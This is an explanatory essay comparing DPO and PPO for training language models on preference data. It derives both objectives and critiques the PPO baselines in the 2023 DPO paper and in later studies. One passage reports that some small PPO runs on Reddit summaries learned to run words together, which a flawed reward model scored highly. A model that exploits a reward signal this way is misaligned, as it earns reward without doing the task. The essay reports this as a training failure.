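# Confounds and evaluation artifacts in early comparisons of DPO with PPO

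## What DPO and PPO do, and what the first comparisons reported

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are algorithms for training a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use this training late in the making of a chatbot, when the model already writes fluent text, to make its answers more useful and better mannered. PPO is a general reinforcement learning method from 2017, and it relies on a separate model that scores responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on the judgments directly, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning.

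Rafailov and colleagues also reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on three tasks. This made DPO attractive, since PPO needed a lot of compute and was often unstable, while DPO took only a few lines of code. Prominent open models were using it within months. Opinion has since shifted, and Lambert (2026) writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO is "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in later comparisons, though he still recommends that most practitioners start with it. Whether the 2023 results supported the claim that DPO is at least as good as PPO depends on which experiments Rafailov and colleagues ran and on what the two algorithms compute.

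### From example answers to a reward model

Developers use PPO in the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts from a model that has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Developers fine-tune this model on example responses to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy when it belongs to the model they are training.

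Next come preference pairs. The SFT model writes two responses to the same prompt and a labeller marks the better one. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. To get from such labels to scores, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

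$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each get half the labels. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response 73% of the labels, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The probabilities depend only on this gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, which makes DPO possible.

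A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Usually it is a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, where $\phi$ are the network's parameters. In effect, the network learns to predict which response the labeller chose.

The last step trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to earn high reward without straying far from where it began:

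$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a low $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model for a small gain in reward.

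### How PPO optimizes the objective

A language model generates text by sampling discrete tokens, so the expected reward cannot be differentiated directly through the sampled text. PPO instead learns by trial and error. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. PPO subtracts a penalty from the score, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and uses the result as the reward. Another network, the critic, predicts the reward from a partial response. PPO raises the probability of the tokens in a response that does better than the critic predicted, and lowers it when the response does worse.

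PPO differs from simpler methods in this family by limiting each update. For every token, it computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved by more than a set margin in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not increase the objective. This keeps one lucky batch from wrecking the policy. After a few updates, PPO discards the responses and samples new ones from the current policy, which makes it an online method.

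A typical PPO run uses four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and critic) and generates new text throughout training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ranks PPO as the most computationally demanding of the online methods it compares, with generation as the bottleneck because tokens must be produced one at a time. DPO needs only batched passes over stored pairs, so its computing profile is close to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of responses and cannot explore others.

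PPO is also harder to implement and tune well. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the updates become noisy without a good baseline for the expected reward, and that the critic meant to estimate this baseline can be hard to train. Batch size, reward scaling and the strength of the penalty matter too.

### How DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model

DPO starts from the objective above and uses the fact that its exact solution has a known form. Written out for a single prompt, the objective is the policy's average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. Some rearranging turns the maximization into minimizing the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimum is that distribution:

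$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Researchers knew this formula well before 2023, but it was hard to use in practice because the rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

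Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the optimal policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

They put this into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels. What remains is a formula for the labeller's choice that contains the optimal policy and the reference model and nothing else. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where the optimal policy stands, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the DPO loss follows. With $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the trainable policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, it reads:

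$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ in place of the score. DPO therefore fits an implicit reward, and fitting that reward also produces the policy.

A made-up example shows how reward maximization and DPO can lead to the same optimal policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the better one has a reward higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Reward maximization multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{1/0.5}$, about 7.4, so the optimal policy gives it a probability of 88%. In the DPO version, labellers prefer the better response 73% of the time, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma(0.5 \times \text{log-odds})$ equals 0.73. The log-odds are then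 2, which again gives odds of about 7.4 to 1.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The weighting matters, since Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a cruder method without it, and the resulting model repeated one word over and over when summarizing Reddit posts.

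The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't change if both rise or fall by the same amount. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, and that of the rejected response falls faster. The lost probability shifts to other responses, possibly ones that appear in no preference pair.

### Why a gap between the two needs an explanation

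If DPO and PPO have the same objective, one can outperform the other only when some ideal condition fails. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods reach the true optimum given unlimited preference data, exact optimization, a reward model that can represent the true reward, and a policy that can represent the optimal policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, have a related result that does not require unlimited data. The two methods return the same policy from the same preference pairs if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions, the policy class contains the solution, and the optimization is exact.

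No real training run fully meets any of these conditions. Optimization is one obvious problem, because a run can stop well short of the best policy it could reach. PPO has more parts that can fail, but DPO can fail too. Lambert recalls a delay after DPO's release while people worked out which data and settings it needed, above all a surprisingly low learning rate. Anyone who tested DPO with ordinary settings during that period might have concluded that it was the weaker algorithm.

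Data coverage can also affect the comparison, because preference pairs sample only a small part of what a model might write. Outside that part, DPO has no training signal, and the model's behavior is a side effect of what it learned from the pairs. PPO does train on text outside the pairs, since the policy keeps generating new samples, but it relies on a reward model that must extrapolate from the same pairs. Which method does better can therefore depend on how good that extrapolation is.

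Shi and colleagues have the most precise results on model fit. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better, because it can search for the best policy the model can represent. If the policy model can represent the optimal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO has the advantage because it never uses the faulty reward model. This second case is realistic, and they mention a well-known OpenAI system in which a reward model of 6 billion parameters guided a policy of 175 billion. When both models are too limited, neither method is better in general.

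Shi and colleagues also show that the methods can perform differently when pairs are limited, even if both models are adequate. In their constructed example, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows, while the error of a reward model that exploits the sparsity falls to roughly $(k\log d)/n$. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, the numerators are 1,000 and about 70, ignoring constants.

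Swamy and colleagues offer a similar but broader explanation. They observe that online methods have tended to win in practice, even though training a reward model first can only lose information from the preference data. They think this is because judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so it takes fewer preference pairs to train a model to judge responses well than to train one to write them well. This explanation is plausible, and their experiments support it more than the alternatives they considered, but they do not claim to have ruled those out.

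The remaining possibility is that the measurement produces the gap. Two equally good policies will get different scores if the judge scores one of them higher for an irrelevant feature, or if the test has too few prompts.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that even in the ideal case, the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough. Algebraically, however, the condition does not seem necessary. In the earlier two-response case, if the reference model favours the worse response by 20 to 1, reward maximization multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4. This leaves the worse response ahead by 2.7 to 1, and the DPO loss has its minimum at exactly those odds. Yang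 and colleagues have described a case where the shared optimum is a bad one, and they grant that RLHF also ends up preferring the rejected response there. This is a fair warning about poor reference models, but it gives no reason to expect the two methods to differ at their optimum.

### The three experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews, Reddit summaries and chatbot replies. They reported win rates, meaning the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to a baseline's. Their judge was GPT-4, and their baseline was a response already in the dataset. They also compared against Best-of-N, which uses a reward model without training the policy further. It samples $N$ responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N is a useful comparison because it depends on a reward model, as PPO does, but avoids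 PPO's optimization. It takes far too much compute for everyday use, since every query requires generating $N$ responses.

| Task | Model | Source of preferences | PPO variant | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: continue a film review with positive sentiment | GPT-2-large | A sentiment classifier, treated as the true reward | PPO on a learned reward model; also PPO on the classifier's own score, in two implementations | True reward at each level of KL divergence from the reference model |
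| TL;DR: summarize a Reddit post | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Human labels from an earlier summarization project | PPO on a learned reward model, from the same SFT model as DPO | GPT-4 win rate over human-written summaries |
| Anthropic HH: reply to a single user query | Pythia-2.8B | Human labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset | A ready-made PPO model from another source; best-of-128 as a stand-in | GPT-4 win rate over the preferred reply in the dataset |

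The IMDb task was designed so that the true reward is known. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens, and the classifier ranked all six pairs for each opening, giving 150,000 pairs in total. The team then made 22 training runs across the various methods, varying how strongly drift from the reference model was limited. Every 100 steps they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives a frontier that shows how much reward a method obtains for a given amount of drift. This is a fairer test than comparing reward alone, because a policy can get more reward by drifting further.

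DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO that received the true reward directly from the classifier. Rafailov and colleagues rightly present this as a striking success for DPO, but the IMDb gap is at least partly evidence about how well PPO was optimized. At a given KL divergence, no policy can earn more true reward than the exact optimum, which PPO with the true reward was trained to reach. If DPO earned more reward at the same KL divergence, those PPO runs had not reached the optimum.

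For TL;DR, an earlier team had collected the human preference pairs using summaries from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. DPO and PPO both started from a publicly available GPT-J model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1 (temperature sets how randomly each token is chosen) and had GPT-4 compare each with the human-written one. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO won 57%, its best result. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate held up better than PPO's, which could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J model. Rafailov and colleagues add that they did little tuning of DPO's $\beta$, so its potential may have been higher.

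Both numbers are win rates against human-written summaries, so they don't show how often DPO's summaries beat PPO's. In a small human study that compared the two directly, raters chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The team also tested both policies on news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a kind of text absent from their preference training. Both win rates against the reference summaries were much lower there, but DPO's was still higher than PPO's, at 36% to 26% at temperature 0 and 31% to 23% at temperature 0.25.

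The dialogue experiment provides the weakest evidence about PPO. No suitable SFT model existed, so the team made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies in the dataset, and then applied DPO. For PPO, they used a model that others had trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the Pythia-2.8B base model. They then treated best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO-level performance, partly because of the TL;DR results. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's preferred replies. This is a good result for DPO, but the comparison with PPO is indirect, since a ready-made PPO model that fails to beat an untuned model is a weak baseline.

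TL;DR was the only task on which the team trained their own PPO policy from human preferences. This is partly an inference, because they state that PPO fine-tuned the same GPT-J model as DPO but don't describe the run in detail. On IMDb the preferences came from a classifier, and in the dialogue task the PPO model came from elsewhere. The 2023 paper's evidence that DPO beats PPO at learning from human preferences is therefore a result of 61% against 57% on Reddit summaries, plus follow-up tests on the same two policies.

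### How the claim spread

Rafailov and colleagues concluded only that DPO was at least as effective as existing methods on the tasks they tried, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They left larger models to future work. Others soon applied DPO to larger models, mostly without running PPO again.

The first DPO model to attract wide attention was Zephyr, in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on synthetic conversations, then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four model-written responses each, all rated by GPT-4. Training took a few hours on 16 graphics processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF. The closest comparison with PPO was the 7-billion-parameter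 version of Xwin-LM, another team's model, which scored 6.19. But Xwin-LM was built on Llama 2 and Zephyr on the stronger Mistral, so the difference in their scores is weak evidence about how DPO compares with PPO.

A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) scaled nearly the same recipe to 70 billion parameters with their Tülu 2 models, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation", a reason unrelated to whether it outperforms PPO. At the largest size, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with GPT-4 as judge, from 86.6% to 95.1%, but lowered the score on a multilingual question-answering test from 53.6 to 35.8. The experiments compare each model with and without DPO, so they show the gains and losses from adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning, but not what PPO would have added.

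In *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects newsletter post about the Tülu 2 release, a Tülu 2 co-author raised possible contamination, because GPT-4 had both rated the training pairs and judged the results. The co-author had not yet heard of any commercial model served through an API that used DPO, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. Developers of open models continued to adopt DPO. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) trained their chat model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on paired feedback, and it scored 8.30 on MT-Bench. They describe this training in one paragraph and ran no PPO arm either.

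*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta explored PPO as well as DPO, and found that DPO needed less compute at large scale and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following. Alongside that statement, the paper gives no scores for the PPO runs and no account of how much effort went into them. Meta's use of DPO also differed somewhat from the 2023 method. Meta collected new preference data in rounds, using the best models from earlier rounds to write the responses, so that the pairs stayed close to what the current policy would write.

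## Was the PPO baseline properly trained?

A fair comparison of two algorithms requires both training runs to come reasonably close to what their algorithm can do. If the PPO run fell well short, a DPO win mostly reflects that run. The PPO baseline has a different problem in each of the three tasks Rafailov and colleagues used. On IMDb, PPO demonstrably failed to reach its own objective. The dialogue task had no usable PPO model. For Reddit summaries, the published details are too sparse to judge the run.

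### PPO with the true reward on IMDb

IMDb allows a check that the other tasks don't, because the sentiment classifier is the true reward and one PPO arm trained directly on its score. Take any penalty strength $\beta$ and let $\pi^*$ be the exact optimum of the training objective. Then for every other policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

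If $\pi$ has the same KL divergence from the reference model as $\pi^*$, the KL terms cancel and $\pi$ cannot have a higher reward. Each value of $\beta$ gives one such optimum, and together these optima form the best possible frontier of true reward against KL divergence. No algorithm can produce a policy above that frontier. DPO's results were above those of PPO trained on the true reward, so PPO's results must have been below the frontier.

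The usual explanations for PPO's worse result don't apply here. The network was large enough, since DPO found a better policy by fine-tuning the same GPT-2-large model. PPO also had more information, because it received the classifier's score for every sample, whereas DPO was trained only on which of two continuations scored higher. Rescaling the reward doesn't explain the gap either, because dividing every reward by 2 has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, which only moves the optimum along the frontier.

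A made-up example shows how a policy can end up below the frontier. Suppose the reference model gives three responses a probability of one third each, and two have a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. A policy that gives the good responses 45% each earns an average reward of 0.9 at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that gives one of them 85% and the other 5% also earns 0.9, but its KL divergence is 0.58, nearly four times as high. Reinforcement learning can produce the second policy if it happens to sample one good response early and keeps reinforcing it. The IMDb curves can't show whether PPO failed in this way or in some other.

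Rafailov and colleagues put work into this baseline and, if anything, tuned PPO more than DPO. They ran two versions of PPO with the true reward, one with a public library's default settings and one of their own. In their own version, they normalized the rewards, tuned the hyperparameters further and used 1,024 samples per PPO step. They made the same changes for PPO with a learned reward model. They tried four settings per algorithm for how far the policy could drift: target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO, and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. Otherwise, they ran DPO with default settings, including a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth.

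"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" correctly presents the IMDb result as one about optimization. A capable team found DPO easier to optimize on a small task, which matters to anyone choosing an algorithm, but the result is much weaker evidence about how PPO performs once someone has it working. PPO with a learned reward model used the same optimizer, so some of its gap to DPO probably also comes from poor optimization, and the experiment can't show how much comes from errors in the reward model.

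### The public dialogue model and its stand-in

For the dialogue task, Rafailov and colleagues used an existing PPO model, *ppo_hh_pythia-6B* (reciprocate, 2023), which a user had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 20 January 2023, four months before the DPO paper. Judging by its name, it was about twice the size of the Pythia-2.8B base model that it failed to beat. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to the dialogue examples of trlX, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), who developed the library, write in *trlX* that PPO "quickly becomes a challenge to implement and scale up to large architectures".

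We can learn almost nothing about PPO from a PPO model that can't beat a smaller model with no preference training. Its training may have failed, or it may have needed a prompt format that nobody tried, although Rafailov and colleagues did search over prompts and temperatures. To their credit, they reported the failure and didn't count it as a win for DPO. Instead, they compared DPO with a best-of-128 baseline that used replies sampled from the SFT model.

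"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" treats Best of 128 as a rough proxy for PPO in its dialogue experiment, because both methods aim for a high score from the same reward model and because of the paper's TL;DR summarization results. The second reason is weak, since it assumes that the PPO run on TL;DR was sound.

The larger problem is that best-of-N can only move a limited distance from the SFT model, and a short calculation gives the limit. Let $u$ be the share of the SFT model's replies that score lower than a given reply. For a single random reply, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ replies it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the reply's original probability. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the KL divergence:

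$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This formula is exact when no two replies have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. For $N = 128$ it gives $4.85 - 0.99$, or about 3.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). PPO has no such limit, and three of its four KL targets on IMDb were above 3.9. Best-of-N would need about 440,000 samples per prompt to reach the highest target, 12.

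PPO could therefore have done better or worse than best-of-128. If the reward model stays accurate as the policy moves away from the SFT model, PPO can find replies that the SFT model would almost never write. If the reward model has flaws, a policy that moves further has more chances to exploit them. Rafailov and colleagues chose 128 because performance levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples. But going from 64 samples to 128 raises the KL limit only from 3.2 nats to 3.9, which gives little idea of what would happen at 8 or 10. DPO's match with best-of-128 is still useful, because DPO got that quality from one sample per query, but it doesn't establish how DPO compares with a competent PPO run on dialogue.

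### The missing settings for Reddit summaries

That leaves TL;DR, the source of the 61% to 57% result. Rafailov and colleagues give their DPO settings: a $\beta$ of 0.5, a batch size of 64, and a learning rate that rises to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps. They say they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$, although 0.5 is five times their usual default, so they presumably had a reason to change it. For PPO, their appendices on implementation and experimental set-up don't give the learning rate, batch size, KL penalty, length or number of random seeds for the TL;DR run. The batch size of 1,024 is for the IMDb experiment. Their description of reward normalization and extra tuning is also about IMDb, and they don't say whether they made the same changes for summarization.

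The effect of temperature is weak evidence that the PPO policy was poorly trained. PPO maximizes the average reward of responses sampled from the policy during training, usually at a temperature near 1, yet the TL;DR policy did worst at high temperatures, close to that usual setting. A strong KL penalty could also explain this by keeping the policy close to its starting point, or the team may have trained at a lower temperature. Without the training settings, nobody can distinguish these explanations from a poor run.

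### What a working PPO run needs

Good written guidance on PPO for language models was scarce in May 2023. One widely used checklist, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), came out that October. As late as 2024, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* reported that several prominent practitioners considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful account for judging the DPO paper. It reproduces OpenAI's original pipeline for the same TL;DR task and lists more than 20 implementation details, several of which look minor but can ruin a run.

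Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each pass, can distort PPO training. PPO depends on the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, which should be exactly 1 before the first update. With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different probabilities even though the model hasn't changed, so the ratios and the estimate of the KL penalty are wrong from the start. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off throughout.

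The critic also needs a good starting point. A critic that starts from scratch predicts rewards poorly, so the first updates push the policy in nearly random directions. Huang and colleagues start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which can already partly predict which summaries score well.

The end-of-text token, which language models emit to mark the end of a response, can cause problems in training. Many developers also use it to pad the texts in a batch to the same length, and then exclude padding from the training loss. This also excludes the real end-of-text tokens, so the model never learns to stop. Unfinished responses are a problem for the reward model too, because its training uses only the score at the final token. Its scores at other positions are meaningless and almost always negative, so a summary that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid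 reward. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token and give unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish in time.

The advantage is the amount by which a response did better or worse than the critic predicted. PPO implementations often normalize advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, the size of each update depends on the reward model's scale, which can differ between reward models. In the Huang experiments, the average score on validation summaries was 0.9 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models and 4.8 for the 6.9-billion ones, but that difference alone doesn't show which summaries were better.

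Batch size matters because each advantage is a noisy estimate from a single sampled response. Averaging over more responses reduces the noise, while in a small batch a few lucky samples can determine the direction of an update. Huang and colleagues use batches of 512 and train on a million sampled summaries, which takes more than eight passes over the Reddit posts.

### What PPO scored on the same task

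With these details, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate for every stage. The judge, GPT-3.5, preferred summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released from the original project.

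This 80% isn't comparable with the 57% that PPO scored in the DPO paper, so it doesn't show that the earlier run was badly broken. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, while Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. The prompts also differed. Rafailov and colleagues told their judge that a good summary is precise and concise, but Huang and colleagues replaced that sentence with a request to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence. The new wording favors long summaries, and the Huang win rates did rise with length. The base models differed too, and "nearly 80%" is the result for the best of several models. Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models, but compared them with reward models only on how accurately they ranked pairs, so there is no DPO win rate to compare with PPO's.

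The 1-billion-parameter runs are more informative about how far to trust any single PPO result. Two of them drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces, in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet the reward model scored this text so highly that, even after the KL penalty, the two runs earned a higher reward than the runs that behaved normally.

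This is the opposite of the IMDb failure, where PPO optimized too little. Either problem can produce a poor PPO score, and a win rate alone doesn't distinguish them, but the training reward and KL divergence together usually do. A team that trained the 1-billion-parameter model only once could easily have reported a collapsed run as PPO's performance, or missed the problem altogether.

### How much tuning changes the result

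Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much individual techniques contribute to PPO's performance. They started from a baseline PPO with batches of 64, then added in turn advantage normalization, larger batches (their default is 512), and a reference model that slowly follows the policy as a moving average of its past parameters. They tested each version on the Anthropic HH dialogues and the APPS and CodeContest programming problems. For dialogue, they report the average score from a separate reward model not used in training. For APPS, they report the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs, and for CodeContest the table below gives the share solved within 1,000 programs.

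| Training | HH reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

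On code, baseline PPO cut the model's score on introductory problems by more than half, while the full recipe raised it above where it began. Someone who had tested only the baseline would have concluded that PPO damages programming ability. On dialogue, the baseline achieved about 94% of the total gain, and all three techniques together added only 0.012. That increase may be noise, since the table gives single values without error bars.

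The contrast is probably due to the sparse code reward. Xu and colleagues gave a program a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The SFT model solved 3.9% of the competition problems in five tries, so between 0.8% and 3.9% of its individual programs were correct. At that rate, only about one or two programs in a batch of 64 receive a reward, and PPO has to learn from those. A dialogue reward model gives every reply a graded score, so each sample provides some information.

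Dialogue results were sensitive to the KL penalty, however. In a separate test on the HH data, Xu and colleagues changed only the strength of the penalty. The reward was 0.720 with a $\beta$ of 0.05 and 0.718 with 0.1, but only 0.629 with 0.2. Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the reward by about seven times as much as the three techniques had raised it. A PPO baseline for dialogue probably doesn't need all three techniques, but it does need a sensible KL penalty.

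The dramatic results on code have little bearing on the DPO paper, which included no code tasks, but the dialogue results are relevant. If a plain PPO run with small batches can clearly improve on its SFT model using the HH data, then the public checkpoint failed because of its own faults, not because PPO generally fails on dialogue. Small batches can't explain the IMDb shortfall, since Rafailov and colleagues used batches twice as large as Xu's default. Tuning also doesn't account for Xu and colleagues' result in PPO's favour on dialogue, since even their baseline scored well above DPO's 0.611.

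The moving reference model complicates comparisons with DPO, which ordinarily keeps its reference model fixed. When the reference follows the policy, the policy can end up much further from the SFT model for the same penalty, so PPO is no longer optimizing quite the same objective. Without the moving reference, PPO still scored 42.3% on introductory problems, so most of the improvement on those doesn't depend on it.

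### A weak PPO arm beside a strong online method

Another 2024 study shows what a weak PPO baseline can do to a conclusion. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models, which start from a well-trained policy and need only modest updates. They recommend a simpler online method called RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It has no critic. For each prompt the policy writes $k$ responses, and RLOO compares the reward of each one with the average reward of the others:

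$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

$R$ is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The policy becomes more likely to write responses that score higher than the others sampled for the same prompt, and less likely to write those that score lower. Ahmadian and colleagues trained every online method with the same reward model and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with each dataset's reference summaries or preferred replies. The table includes two intermediate methods. REINFORCE uses a single response and a running average of past rewards, while vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's critic but removes its limit on update size.

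| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

DPO trails PPO by 1 point on summaries but beats it by 9.8 and 29.9 points on dialogue. RLOO beats PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points on the same three tasks, and it beats DPO on all of them, so the reward models were good enough for online training to outperform DPO. DPO's 30-point win over PPO on the Llama model reflects a PPO run that went badly, not the limits of what reinforcement learning can do with those preferences.

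The length of the PPO replies also suggests that the baseline was poorly trained. On HH with Llama, they averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. A policy that answers open-ended questions in a dozen words has probably converged on a narrow range of outputs, and a GPT-4 judge asked which reply is more helpful will seldom choose its replies.

Ahmadian and colleagues did some tuning of PPO, trying two learning rates for it and three for RLOO. They also found a large effect from $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions when it estimates an advantage. At 1, PPO uses the full reward the response received, and at lower values the critic's predictions replace more of that reward. In their runs, reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went down from 1. Vanilla policy gradient, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1 without PPO's limit on updates,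 beat their PPO by 20 points on HH with Llama. Three experienced teams working in the same year had not settled on a standard way to run PPO. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 within PPO itself, while Huang and colleagues used 0.95, and the policy's learning rate ranged from $10^{-6}$ in the Ahmadian runs to $10^{-5}$ in Xu's.

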